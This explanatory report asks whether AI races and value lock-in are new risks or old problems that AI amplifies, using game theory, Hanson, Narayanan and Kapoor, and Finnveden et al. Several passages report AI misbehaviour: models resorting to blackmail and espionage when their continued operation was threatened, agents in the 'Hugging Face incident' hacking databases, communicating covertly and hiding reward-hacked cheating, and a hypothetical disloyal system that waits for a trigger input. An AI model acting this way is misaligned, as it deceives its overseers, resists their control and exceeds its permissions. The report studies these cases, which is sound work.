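# Are coordination failures and value lock-in AI risks, or general problems that AI amplifies?

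## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A coordination problem occurs when people who each act reasonably reach a result that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Value lock-in occurs when the values held by those with power become so settled that values outside a narrow set are very unlikely to replace them later. Both come up regularly in writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), but long before computers existed, fishing fleets emptied shared waters and whole societies kept slavery for centuries. The question is whether these problems are risks of AI or general problems that AI makes larger, faster or longer lasting. How they are classified affects who works on them and how those people explain the danger to everyone else.

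A conversation at Davos in January 2026 between Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, shows why the answer is not obvious. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis says that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society can get the change right, but that this "would require some coordination." Amodei expected AI that outdoes humans at everything within a year or two, wished for the five to ten years that Hassabis forecast, and asked why the industry could not slow down to match. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, replied that they could just slow down. Amodei disagreed, saying that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*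 reports that on another panel that week, Hassabis said he thought he would back a pause if every company and country joined in. Neither man said on stage that his own company would slow down.

The position has shifted since then, though not by much. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the pace. He distinguished what Anthropic could do alone (let outside evaluators work inside the company) from steps that would require the whole industry and steps that would require agreement between governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. By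 the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the first training stage of a new model by at least six weeks, following delays at OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still paired the company's voluntary steps with principles for legislation that would also bind its competitors.

Much of the Davos exchange would still apply if the two companies were two fishing fleets, or two navies building battleships before 1914. That is a reason to think that AI is only the latest case of an old problem. But part of what worried the two men has no counterpart in fishing or naval rivalry. When asked what to watch over the coming year, Amodei named AI systems that build AI systems, and Hassabis agreed.

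### Two kinds of coordination problem

Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, would write the Davos case as a table. Each company either slows down or keeps its pace. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to company A, and the second is its value to company B. The numbers come from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma in *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2009). He gives them for one player, and they are the same for the other.

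| | B slows down | B keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A keeps its pace | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by keeping its pace. If B keeps its pace, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by keeping its pace. So whatever B does, A does better by refusing to cooperate, which game theorists call defecting. B can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down.

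A promise to slow down does not help, because each company would still gain by breaking it unless the payoffs change. A 2-point fine on any company that keeps its pace would lower the payoff of 4 to 2 and the payoff of 2 to 0, so slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other company does.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a collective action problem, a coordination problem in which each party gains by leaving others to provide a shared benefit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply this model to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They say a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, and defects if it lets that level drop. They compare this with two problems that don't involve AI, pollution and price wars. In a price war, companies that undercut one another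 all lose while their customers gain, so a coordination failure is by definition bad for the parties involved but not necessarily for outsiders. They think a race to cut corners on AI safety would be bad for outsiders too, because the public bears much of the harm.

In a dilemma, the parties are tempted to defect but prefer joint restraint to joint defection. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a set of payoffs in which the unsafe choice is always better for the individual player, but two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones in each round. Game theorists call that game Deadlock, and on those payoffs alone the players have nothing to gain from coordinating. Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos are evidence that their case is different, but the evidence is weak because a chief executive can wish aloud that everyone would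 slow down without giving anything up. A six-week delay is stronger evidence of what a company wants, because the company gives something up by delaying.

The stag hunt has another structure. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces it to a story in Rousseau's *A Discourse on Inequality*: a party hunting a deer needs every man to stay at his post, and then a hare runs past one of them. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* gives these payoffs, with a rabbit for the hare:

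| | B hunts the stag | B hunts the hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts the stag | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| A hunts the hare | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here nobody gains by abandoning a partner who keeps hunting the stag, because a share of the stag is worth 5 and a hare only 4. Doubt can still make cooperation fail, because if A expects B to chase the hare, A does better to chase it too and get 2 rather than 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt the hare. These are called Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone.

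How much trust A needs depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B staying at his post. Hunting the stag is worth 5*p* to A on average, and hunting the hare is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the stag is the better bet when *p* is above two thirds. Above that point, the hunters don't need fines or police to make them cooperate. Skyrms illustrates the same game with two men in a rowing boat who have one oar each. If only one of them rows, the boat goes in circles.

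The stag hunt is a coordination problem but not a collective action problem in the sense used here, since a hunter who leaves the work to the other gains nothing from the other's effort. Askell and colleagues define collective action problems more broadly, as including any case in which each party thinks defection is in its interest given what it expects the others to do. Their definition covers a stag hunt in which the hunters distrust one another.

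Observers disagree about which game the AI companies and their governments are playing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites other theorists who see a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Its own formal model of two rival states allows for either game, depending partly on how bad the states think a loss of control would be. The choice of game matters for policy because parties in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement, while parties in a stag hunt need good reason to believe one another, and a way to check may be all they lack.

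### Path dependence, lock-in and value lock-in

The other terms concern how long outcomes last, which matters because a bad outcome is less worrying if people can soon reverse it. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. For example, a country's traffic could keep to either side of the road, but early habit settled which one, and every later driver had good reason to follow. Path dependence need not be permanent, though. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight in 1967.

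*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines lock-in as an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain. Before the event, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have a probability worth considering. Probability here means roughly the forecast of an observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition. So would a wave of space settlement in which independent groups set off in different directions and no one could ever coordinate them again.

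Similarly, before value lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reserve the term "global value lock-in" for cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-term future is. No regime in history has lasted anywhere near that long. They mention Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after twelve years. Economists also use "lock-in" when a market stays with an inferior technology for a few decades, so people who disagree about whether lock-in is an old problem may have very different lengths of time in mind.

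The before-and-after definition of lock-in, which is based on uncertainty, covers cases in which change is possible but will not happen. For example, rulers might be able to reform their society at any time but never want to. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), regards such cases as among the most important. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), instead defined lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Whether that definition covers the rulers depends on whose options one counts.

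Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of lock-in does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess about how to live from one that reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but would still listen to a good argument. The definition also covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. A permanent guarantee of basic human rights could count as lock-in, so calling something lock-in does not by itself mean that it is bad.

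MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he writes that no sharp boundary divides lock-in from the rest of path dependence, since nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". On his reading, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path dependence. Anyone who claims that AI brings something new therefore has to show how much less open the future becomes, for how long, and through what cause, and not just apply the word lock-in.

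### Four tests

People who disagree about whether a problem "belongs" to AI may be answering different questions. This report uses four tests to separate these questions. The tests are a working tool, not an established scheme from the literature, and a problem may pass some and fail others.

- A problem passes the origin test if it would not exist without AI.
- It passes the mechanism test if AI adds a causal route to the bad outcome that was absent before, even where the outcome itself is an old one.
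- It passes the size test if AI changes its scale or duration enough to matter in kind, as when a setback that societies used to recover from becomes one that they do not.
- It passes the remedy test if the solution requires work specific to AI, such as a method for checking what a company is training, and the general tools of law and diplomacy would not be enough.

An amplifier here means something that makes an existing problem larger, faster or longer lasting without adding a new cause. A problem that AI only amplifies therefore fails the tests of origin and mechanism, but it can still pass the test of size and may be more urgent than a new problem.

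The tests can give different results for the same problem, as they do for war when "nuclear weapons" replaces "AI" in each test. War fails the origin test because people fought wars for thousands of years before 1945. It does better on the mechanism test, since a government with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and a false alarm could start a nuclear exchange within minutes. It passes the size test because one day of nuclear war could kill more people than years of earlier fighting did.

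Treaties are an old remedy, but negotiators had to fit nuclear treaties to what their instruments could detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* recalls that the 1963 test ban covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but left out underground tests, which no one could detect from a distance. The later SALT agreements capped missiles, which a satellite can count. Someone who called nuclear war just another form of war would be right about its origin but would not know from that how to write the treaties.

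The same article argues that AI makes the verification problem harder, because a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Roussel and colleagues see another difference from nuclear weapons, which is that an AI system beyond anyone's control would threaten its developer as much as the developer's rival. This difference is limited, because a full nuclear exchange would also ruin the side that began it.

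The Davos case fails the origin test on almost any reading, because rivals have long been unable to trust each other to hold back. Most of the disagreement is about the other three tests, and there are four views.

One answer is that coordination failures and lock-in are old, general problems that AI amplifies by speeding them up or enlarging them. Another is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human can, would make permanent lock-in possible for the first time. A third is that AI removes the human participation that keeps institutions in check. For example, LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because their values and interests differ from the president's. The last is that the danger comes from how AI and its social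 setting shape each other, and does not require any single accident or ill-intentioned user. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe named this structural risk in 2019.

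## The view that these are old problems which AI speeds up or enlarges

On this view, humanity was already heading for races between reckless companies and for a future whose values nobody alive today would endorse, so stopping AI research tomorrow would prevent neither. People who take this view can still think AI is harmful. The economist Robin Hanson holds the boldest version, that our descendants were going to have values strange to us whether or not anyone built AI.

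### Hanson on the fear of the future

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, thousands of people signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that such people feared the future in general. In four decades among futurists, he had found that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He wrote that they usually comfort themselves by dismissing such descriptions as science fiction, but chatbots had made that harder.

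Hanson's argument has three premises. Human cultures are very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change. Past trends and the best theories suggest that both kinds of change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. He calls such descendants "unaligned", a word AI researchers use for systems that pursue something other than what their developers or users intend.

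If the economy sped up fiftyfold and culture kept pace, a decade would bring as much cultural change as 500 years would at today's rate. People alive now might therefore meet these unaligned descendants, come into conflict with them and find them more powerful.

Hanson compares this with the scenario that frightened his readers most, in which one AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone. He sees three main differences in that scenario: the successors would be machines, the change would come faster (implausibly fast, he thinks), and a single AI would be less likely than a whole world to respect the property of obsolete humans. Ordinary descendants might let their elders retire and live off their investments, but Hanson thinks that is far from certain either.

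Hanson extended the reasoning to other social problems in a longer essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* AI may worsen inequality and environmental destruction and strengthen armies and police, but it may also help the people trying to solve these problems. AI, he writes, "just doesn't seem to be the fundamental problem here." He says much the same about the fear that endless change will take civilisation somewhere nobody wants. A central power able to control change worldwide could prevent that, and he grants that the idea may be worth considering, but such a power could also bring about value lock-in.

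The second and third premises are weaker than the first. Hanson offers no measure of cultural change in the blog post, so a reader cannot tell how closely culture has tracked the economy. He also needs a cause for the fiftyfold acceleration, and in the Quillette essay he suggests that an economy dominated by AI might grow so fast that people would live through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. If AI causes the acceleration, the same drift in values would take far longer without it, which makes AI an amplifier in Hanson's account.

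His argument is also about values that change too fast, whereas value lock-in means that values stop changing. If anything, malleable cultures and rapid change are reasons to expect that bad values will not last.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Hanson in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He separates the claim that AI systems will be more like us than people worried about AI expect from the claim that future humans will be less like us. He finds the first under-argued. Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like people because they will have to fill roles made for people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the economy will have values similar to ours.

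The second claim interests Carlsmith more, though he has doubts about the history. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, Aristotle might come to agree, and abolition would then be a change he endorsed on reflection. Hanson denies that reason did much to change values, and Carlsmith grants this for the sake of argument. If future humans would create a world that is worthless to us even after full reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has reason to influence human values as well as those of AIs. So Hanson has pointed to a further problem, but has not made the problem of AI's values any smaller. Carlsmith is somewhat uncomfortable with the idea of steering future people's values, and he wants to leave room for moral progress, which fixing today's values in place would not do.

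Carlsmith also distinguishes making the future good from keeping everyone alive. Most people who responded to Hanson's post made a similar distinction. They feared unaligned AI far more than unaligned humans because they presumed that such humans would still share much more of what we value. Hanson complained that they couldn't explain why. He added that they were assuming human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, and asked how sure they were of that.

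Hanson gives his reason for doubt in the Quillette essay. He says economists think people refrain from robbing one another mainly because they fear legal punishment and social disapproval, rather than out of altruism. Working adults could band together, kill all the retirees and take their property, but anyone who starts one such grab has to fear becoming the target of the next. Hanson expects similar restraints to work on AIs.

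But a rule that protects retirees also protects workers, who expect to retire one day, whereas no AI system expects to become human. Carlsmith similarly argues that Hanson too readily assumes the law will still protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson, saying that clever people have never united against everyone else and that AIs may be just as divided. Such divisions would make a single takeover less likely, but humans could still lose their property or their lives in a conflict between groups of AIs.

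### Toyama's law of amplification

Kentaro Toyama, now at the University of Michigan, came to the old-problem view by watching technology projects fail. He oversaw about fifty projects, including educational software and health videos for rural villagers. *How the human condition limits the power of technology* describes his experience that the pilots generally went well, but the same inventions did nothing or did harm once indifferent administrators took them over. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the defining factor was the people who carried out the work. In *Boston Review* (2010), he wrote that technology is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity". His book *Geek Heresy*, which Newport quotes, calls this the Law of Amplification and compares technology to a lever.

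In an article that Picciano quotes, Toyama predicts that technology will help education where it is already going well, do little for mediocre systems and possibly cause outright harm in dysfunctional schools. This amounts to saying that technology multiplies a school's existing effect, whereas its promoters assume that it adds to it. Suppose a good school raises its pupils' scores by 4 points a year, a mediocre one leaves them unchanged, and a dysfunctional one lowers them by 2. A technology that added 2 points everywhere would benefit all three. A technology that multiplied each school's effect by 1.5 would raise the good school's gain to 6 points, do nothing for the mediocre school and deepen the dysfunctional school's loss to 3.

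Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, identifies three differences between people that technology turns into larger differences in results: their access to it, their capacity to use it and their motivation. Giving everyone the technology removes only the first, so the other two would still lead to unequal results.

Toyama was writing about telecentres, television and mobile phones, but the thesis implies that AI's effects should also vary with the institutions it enters. The same system should help an honest tax office catch cheats and a corrupt one choose whom to extort. AI should also make it easier for governments to monitor a treaty they already want to keep, and for a ruler to silence critics he already wants to silence. Evidence that AI pushes good and bad institutions in the same direction, whatever the people in them want, would count against the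 thesis.

### When an AI does what nobody intended

Some AI systems have done things that nobody asked them to do, and it is hard to see whose intent they were amplifying. Researchers at Anthropic ran simulations in which models faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. Many leading models, including those of other developers, resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies.

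Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that a model that blackmails someone has generalised from human behaviour and is amplifying it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from laws, contracts, treaties and disputes, and in many of these a stronger party forces terms on a weaker one. Blackmail combines that coercion with a price for keeping information secret. The researchers place it on a continuum with unequal treaties and a monopolist's take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

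The paper also argues that societies have repeatedly invented technologies that increased their power to extract resources or coerce one another, but have failed to develop institutions to match. When power grows faster than collective governance, people settle on strategies that are rational for each of them but destructive for all, even if nobody means any harm. The paper's examples are arms races, financial crises and environmental damage, and it treats alignment failure as the newest case. This pattern almost exactly fits the earlier definition of a coordination problem. However, the paper supports its claim with a list of cases and doesn't measure how often governance kept up.

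In November 2026, two longtime advocates of technological progress made a similar argument in Breakthrough Journal. They say they have no special knowledge of AI and draw on careers spent separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. They learned from that work that new risks usually "look a lot more like the old risks" than people acknowledge, and that the necessary remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than either people alarmed by these risks or their critics think.

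Their main case is the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. In the incident, AI agents communicated covertly through message boards, broke their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The two writers explain this without supposing that the agents had a will of their own. Human hackers have used many of these methods for decades. During training, undetected cheating earned rewards, which reinforced both the cheating and the concealment. OpenAI's staff then gave the agents impossible tasks and a poorly secured test environment, with the standard safeguards switched off.

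The explanation is persuasive, but it supports the old-problem view less than the writers suggest. Although the tactics were old, they came from a training procedure that rewarded concealment its designers never noticed. That process has no close equivalent in the history of hacking, and correcting it requires people who understand how to train models. The two writers also say that AI is surely creating new risks, but they dispute what sort of risks these are and think the greater danger is how humans will use the tools.

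### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most detailed statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

They say that arms races are an old coordination problem. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines had races to the bottom on safety because companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. Regulation that made companies pay for poor safety ended these races, much as the fine does in the prisoner's dilemma.

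Narayanan and Kapoor think the same forces affect AI, and give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, came to lead the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Toyama's law predicts this sort of variation between organisations, although three companies are weak evidence for it.

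They also offer social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to build ever more compelling feeds, and neither customers nor regulators did much to restrain them, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. Ordinary regulation may therefore restrain an AI race only where people can see who caused an accident.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves out much of what Hassabis and Amodei discussed at Davos, which was the pace of AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it, because they think both harm and benefit come mainly from deployment. They also exclude military AI.

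Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as an "amplifier of existing instabilities" when it comes to inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They think these dangers matter far more than an AI catastrophe if AI is normal technology. They also reject relabelling existing risks as AI risks. Terrorists may use AI to plan a biological attack, but information about such weapons is already online. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, bioterrorism is therefore no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and controls on dangerous materials help in either case.

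The prediction of slow change rests on a distinction between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. The last step was slow for electric power. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the productivity gains hardly showed, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that coordination problems themselves delay adoption. This means that a coordination failure older than AI can also hold AI back. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

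Critics doubt both their forecast and the conclusion they draw from it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because a technology that differs in kind may also have gradual effects at first.

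In spring 2026, the economic part of the forecast was holding up. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), cite the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly. Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that deployment is not diffusion, meaning that a company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people before many of them use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. That share rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing models for users, so not every barrier takes decades to remove.

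Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because skilled humans are already near the limit of what anyone can foresee. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they did not mean a biological limit, since people forecast with data, training and software, and better AI may improve their forecasts too. This reply makes the prediction harder to test, because progress in AI can also raise human scores. The prediction would still fail if AI systems clearly and repeatedly beat trained teams that had only simple tools.

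Narayanan and Kapoor have made some concessions about what AI can do. In May 2026, they and three colleagues wrote in their newsletter that there was mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself, much the same development that worried Amodei and Hassabis at Davos.

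Narayanan and Kapoor say in their essay on government intervention that slow diffusion offers little protection against people who use AI to do harm, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They still see a precedent in the internet, which made it possible for fifteen-year-olds to bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might again give attackers the advantage for a time, and they do not expect the transition to be smooth.

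### When speed defeats the old remedies

The most serious objection to the old-problem view is that, although AI does amplify old problems, this is not reassuring, because remedies take time. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, but boilers kept exploding, and it passed a stronger law in 1852. Congress could fail the first time and try again because each explosion killed only the people nearby.

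Suppose a government needs ten years to get from the first clear harm to a rule that works. A harm that doubles every ten years will be twice as large when the rule takes effect, while one that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large. The two cases differ only in how fast the harm grows, but in the second there may be little left for the rule to protect.

Sornette and colleagues, who place AI in a long line of old failures, also make this objection. They argue that societies have lived with conflicting goals and poor governance because decisions took time, failures in one area did not immediately spread to others, and institutions were slow to act. In their view, these frictions left a margin for error, much of which AGI would remove. Their examples include the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms reacting to one another within milliseconds sent share prices plunging, and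 the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when an automated system warned of an American missile attack.

The Flash Crash supports both sides. Speed turned an ordinary sell-off into a market failure that no human trader could have stopped in time. But the market recovered the same day, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the crash as a success for regulation because it led to new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. People can learn from a disaster however fast it happens, as long as they survive it, but a nuclear exchange or a regime that can no longer be removed would leave no chance to try again.

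Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safety regulation might be harder for AI if adoption were so rapid that regulators could not intervene until it was too late, but in 2025 they had seen no such adoption in consequential tasks. Their disagreement with Sornette and colleagues is therefore largely about how fast people adopt AI, which observers can measure. Hanson's position is awkward because he assumes a fiftyfold acceleration but still relies on laws and norms that people developed at the old speed.

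Of the four tests, the view clearly wins on origin, since none of its critics claims that reckless competition or the drift of values between generations began with AI. It also does well on mechanism when companies cut corners at the public's expense, because the history of meatpacking explains their incentives without mentioning AI. It does less well on mechanism when AI systems learn during training to deceive, or when humans no longer hold most of the power behind the law.

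This view leaves the size test open, because the people who call AI an amplifier disagree about how much and how quickly it will amplify these problems. The remedy test depends partly on the answer. If change takes decades, regulators can work sector by sector, as they did with steamboats and aircraft. If it takes a few years, they will need defences in place before the first serious failure. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could build it with ordinary tools, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find their security flaws, but in their own account of 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor describe the government response so far as underwhelming.

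## The view that AI makes permanent lock-in possible for the first time

When the first steamboat law failed, Congress could pass another. People living under terrible governments have usually had second chances too, because their rulers eventually lost a war, fell out with their generals or died. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which first appeared in October 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could put an end to such second chances.

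Attempts to make values permanent are old. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. According to MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the campaign killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Yet the Church could not secure its own doctrine, and it lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism in the sixteenth century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a ruler with AGI could both destroy rival values and keep the winning ones from changing.

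### What has ended regimes until now

Finnveden and colleagues list four causes that have brought down governments and ask whether each would still operate in a world with AGI. The causes overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete.

Foreigners have ended many regimes. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded it. Outsiders can also change a society without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. AGI alone would not remove foreign influence as a cause of change. That would take a world government, and the paper claims only that a large enough part of the world could set one up if it wanted to.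 The absence of a world government so far is weak evidence against this claim, because for most of history nobody had the technology to run one.

Rulers also age and die, and their successors may want something different. In a democracy the whole electorate gradually turns over. AGI might speed up medical research enough to stop human ageing. Even if it did not, AI systems would not age, and with copies in many places, no accident or assassination could destroy them all.

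New technology can change which values succeed. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology. It could stop mattering much sooner if one coalition were so far ahead, and had so many loyal AI systems, that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

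Finally, a regime can be overthrown from within. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, though this includes suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police launch them or stand aside. If AI systems loyal to the regime replaced soldiers and police, rebellions could not succeed this way. Other rebellions succeed even though the state's supporters fight back, but these would fail if the regime were powerful enough relative to its population.

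Removing only one cause of state failure may not make states last much longer. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of farming societies in the Old World. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, but they did not last correspondingly longer because every one collapsed from within. The model assumes that a state fails when its elite outgrows the positions available, which would not apply to a government of AI systems. Still, the simulation shows why the argument for permanent lock-in has to address all the causes at once.

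### How an institution could keep its values

The argument starts with how a group's values can be preserved. Through writing, the people who wrote the Bible influenced others thousands of years later, but nobody can ask them what they would think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues expect that people could one day preserve whole minds, either as digital copies of human brains or as AI systems that had spent a long time learning exactly what some founding group wanted. Later generations could then ask these minds new questions.

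Digital storage can also be almost free of error. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of damage in a given year, independently of the other copies, and that a machine compares the copies every year and restores the version that most of them share. With three copies, the chance that at least two are damaged in the same year is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, the chance that at least three are damaged is about 1 in 100,000. The risk falls exponentially as copies are added, and modern error-correcting codes are far more efficient than plain copying. Computation can be protected in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. A computation of *w* steps then takes about *w* log *w* steps, which is practical even when *w* is huge. Independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but an earthquake could destroy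 every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

Stored values have no effect unless someone acts on them. Today a ruler can delegate only to other people, who also care about their own survival, status and families. An institution with AGI could hand every essential task to systems that pursue its goals and little else. According to the paper, however, nobody yet knows how to build such systems, and developers currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling people. Its case for eventual success is that developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises and may learn to read its goals directly from its internal workings.

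Even with error correction, an AI system that governs anything has to learn about the world, and learning may shift its values if they are bound up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to keep the institution stable even if individual systems drift. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it only the information it needs, and ask for a judgement. It could also start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. It could frequently reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. For work that takes too long for frequent resets, such as research, other copies that had spent less time on the problem would have to approve each result.

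The institution could also take a majority vote among systems with slightly different experiences. But voting only removes drift that is effectively random. If a good argument against the founding values persuades every copy that encounters it, the majority vote will change too. The paper argues that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems from encountering that argument by forbidding philosophy, or even by halting all technological and social change. This could preserve values that would not survive reflection, and the mechanism works best for the repressive kind of regime that most people would least want to live under.

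Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives an input its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The proposed remedies are to supervise a system closely whenever it receives such an input, and to inspect its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. The paper assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. In 2022, eight advanced Nvidia chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between about sixfold and 300-fold per decade, so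 after ten more years at those rates the annual cost would be between about $290 and $15,000. The authors suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unsettled parts of space.

### Feasible, if two conditions hold

The argument depends on a reliable way to align AI systems with their makers' goals. Finnveden and colleagues do not predict that anyone will find one in time, but they point out that failure would probably still change the world, because misaligned AI systems might take control instead.

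Lock-in also needs an institution strong enough to defend itself against everyone else. The paper claims that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the major economic and military powers backed its creation and gave it the means to defend itself.

The paper says repeatedly that this is a claim about feasibility, not a forecast. There are reasons to expect some people to try to build an institution that they could not later change, though perhaps almost nobody would. Some dictators have wanted lasting influence, and many ordinary people would like a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. AGI might also speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need a far more stable political order just to live out their lives in safety. Once they had built that order, making it more stable still might take little extra effort.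 The paper also allows that values could settle down without deliberate effort, given technological maturity, human immortality and cheap, reliable alignment.

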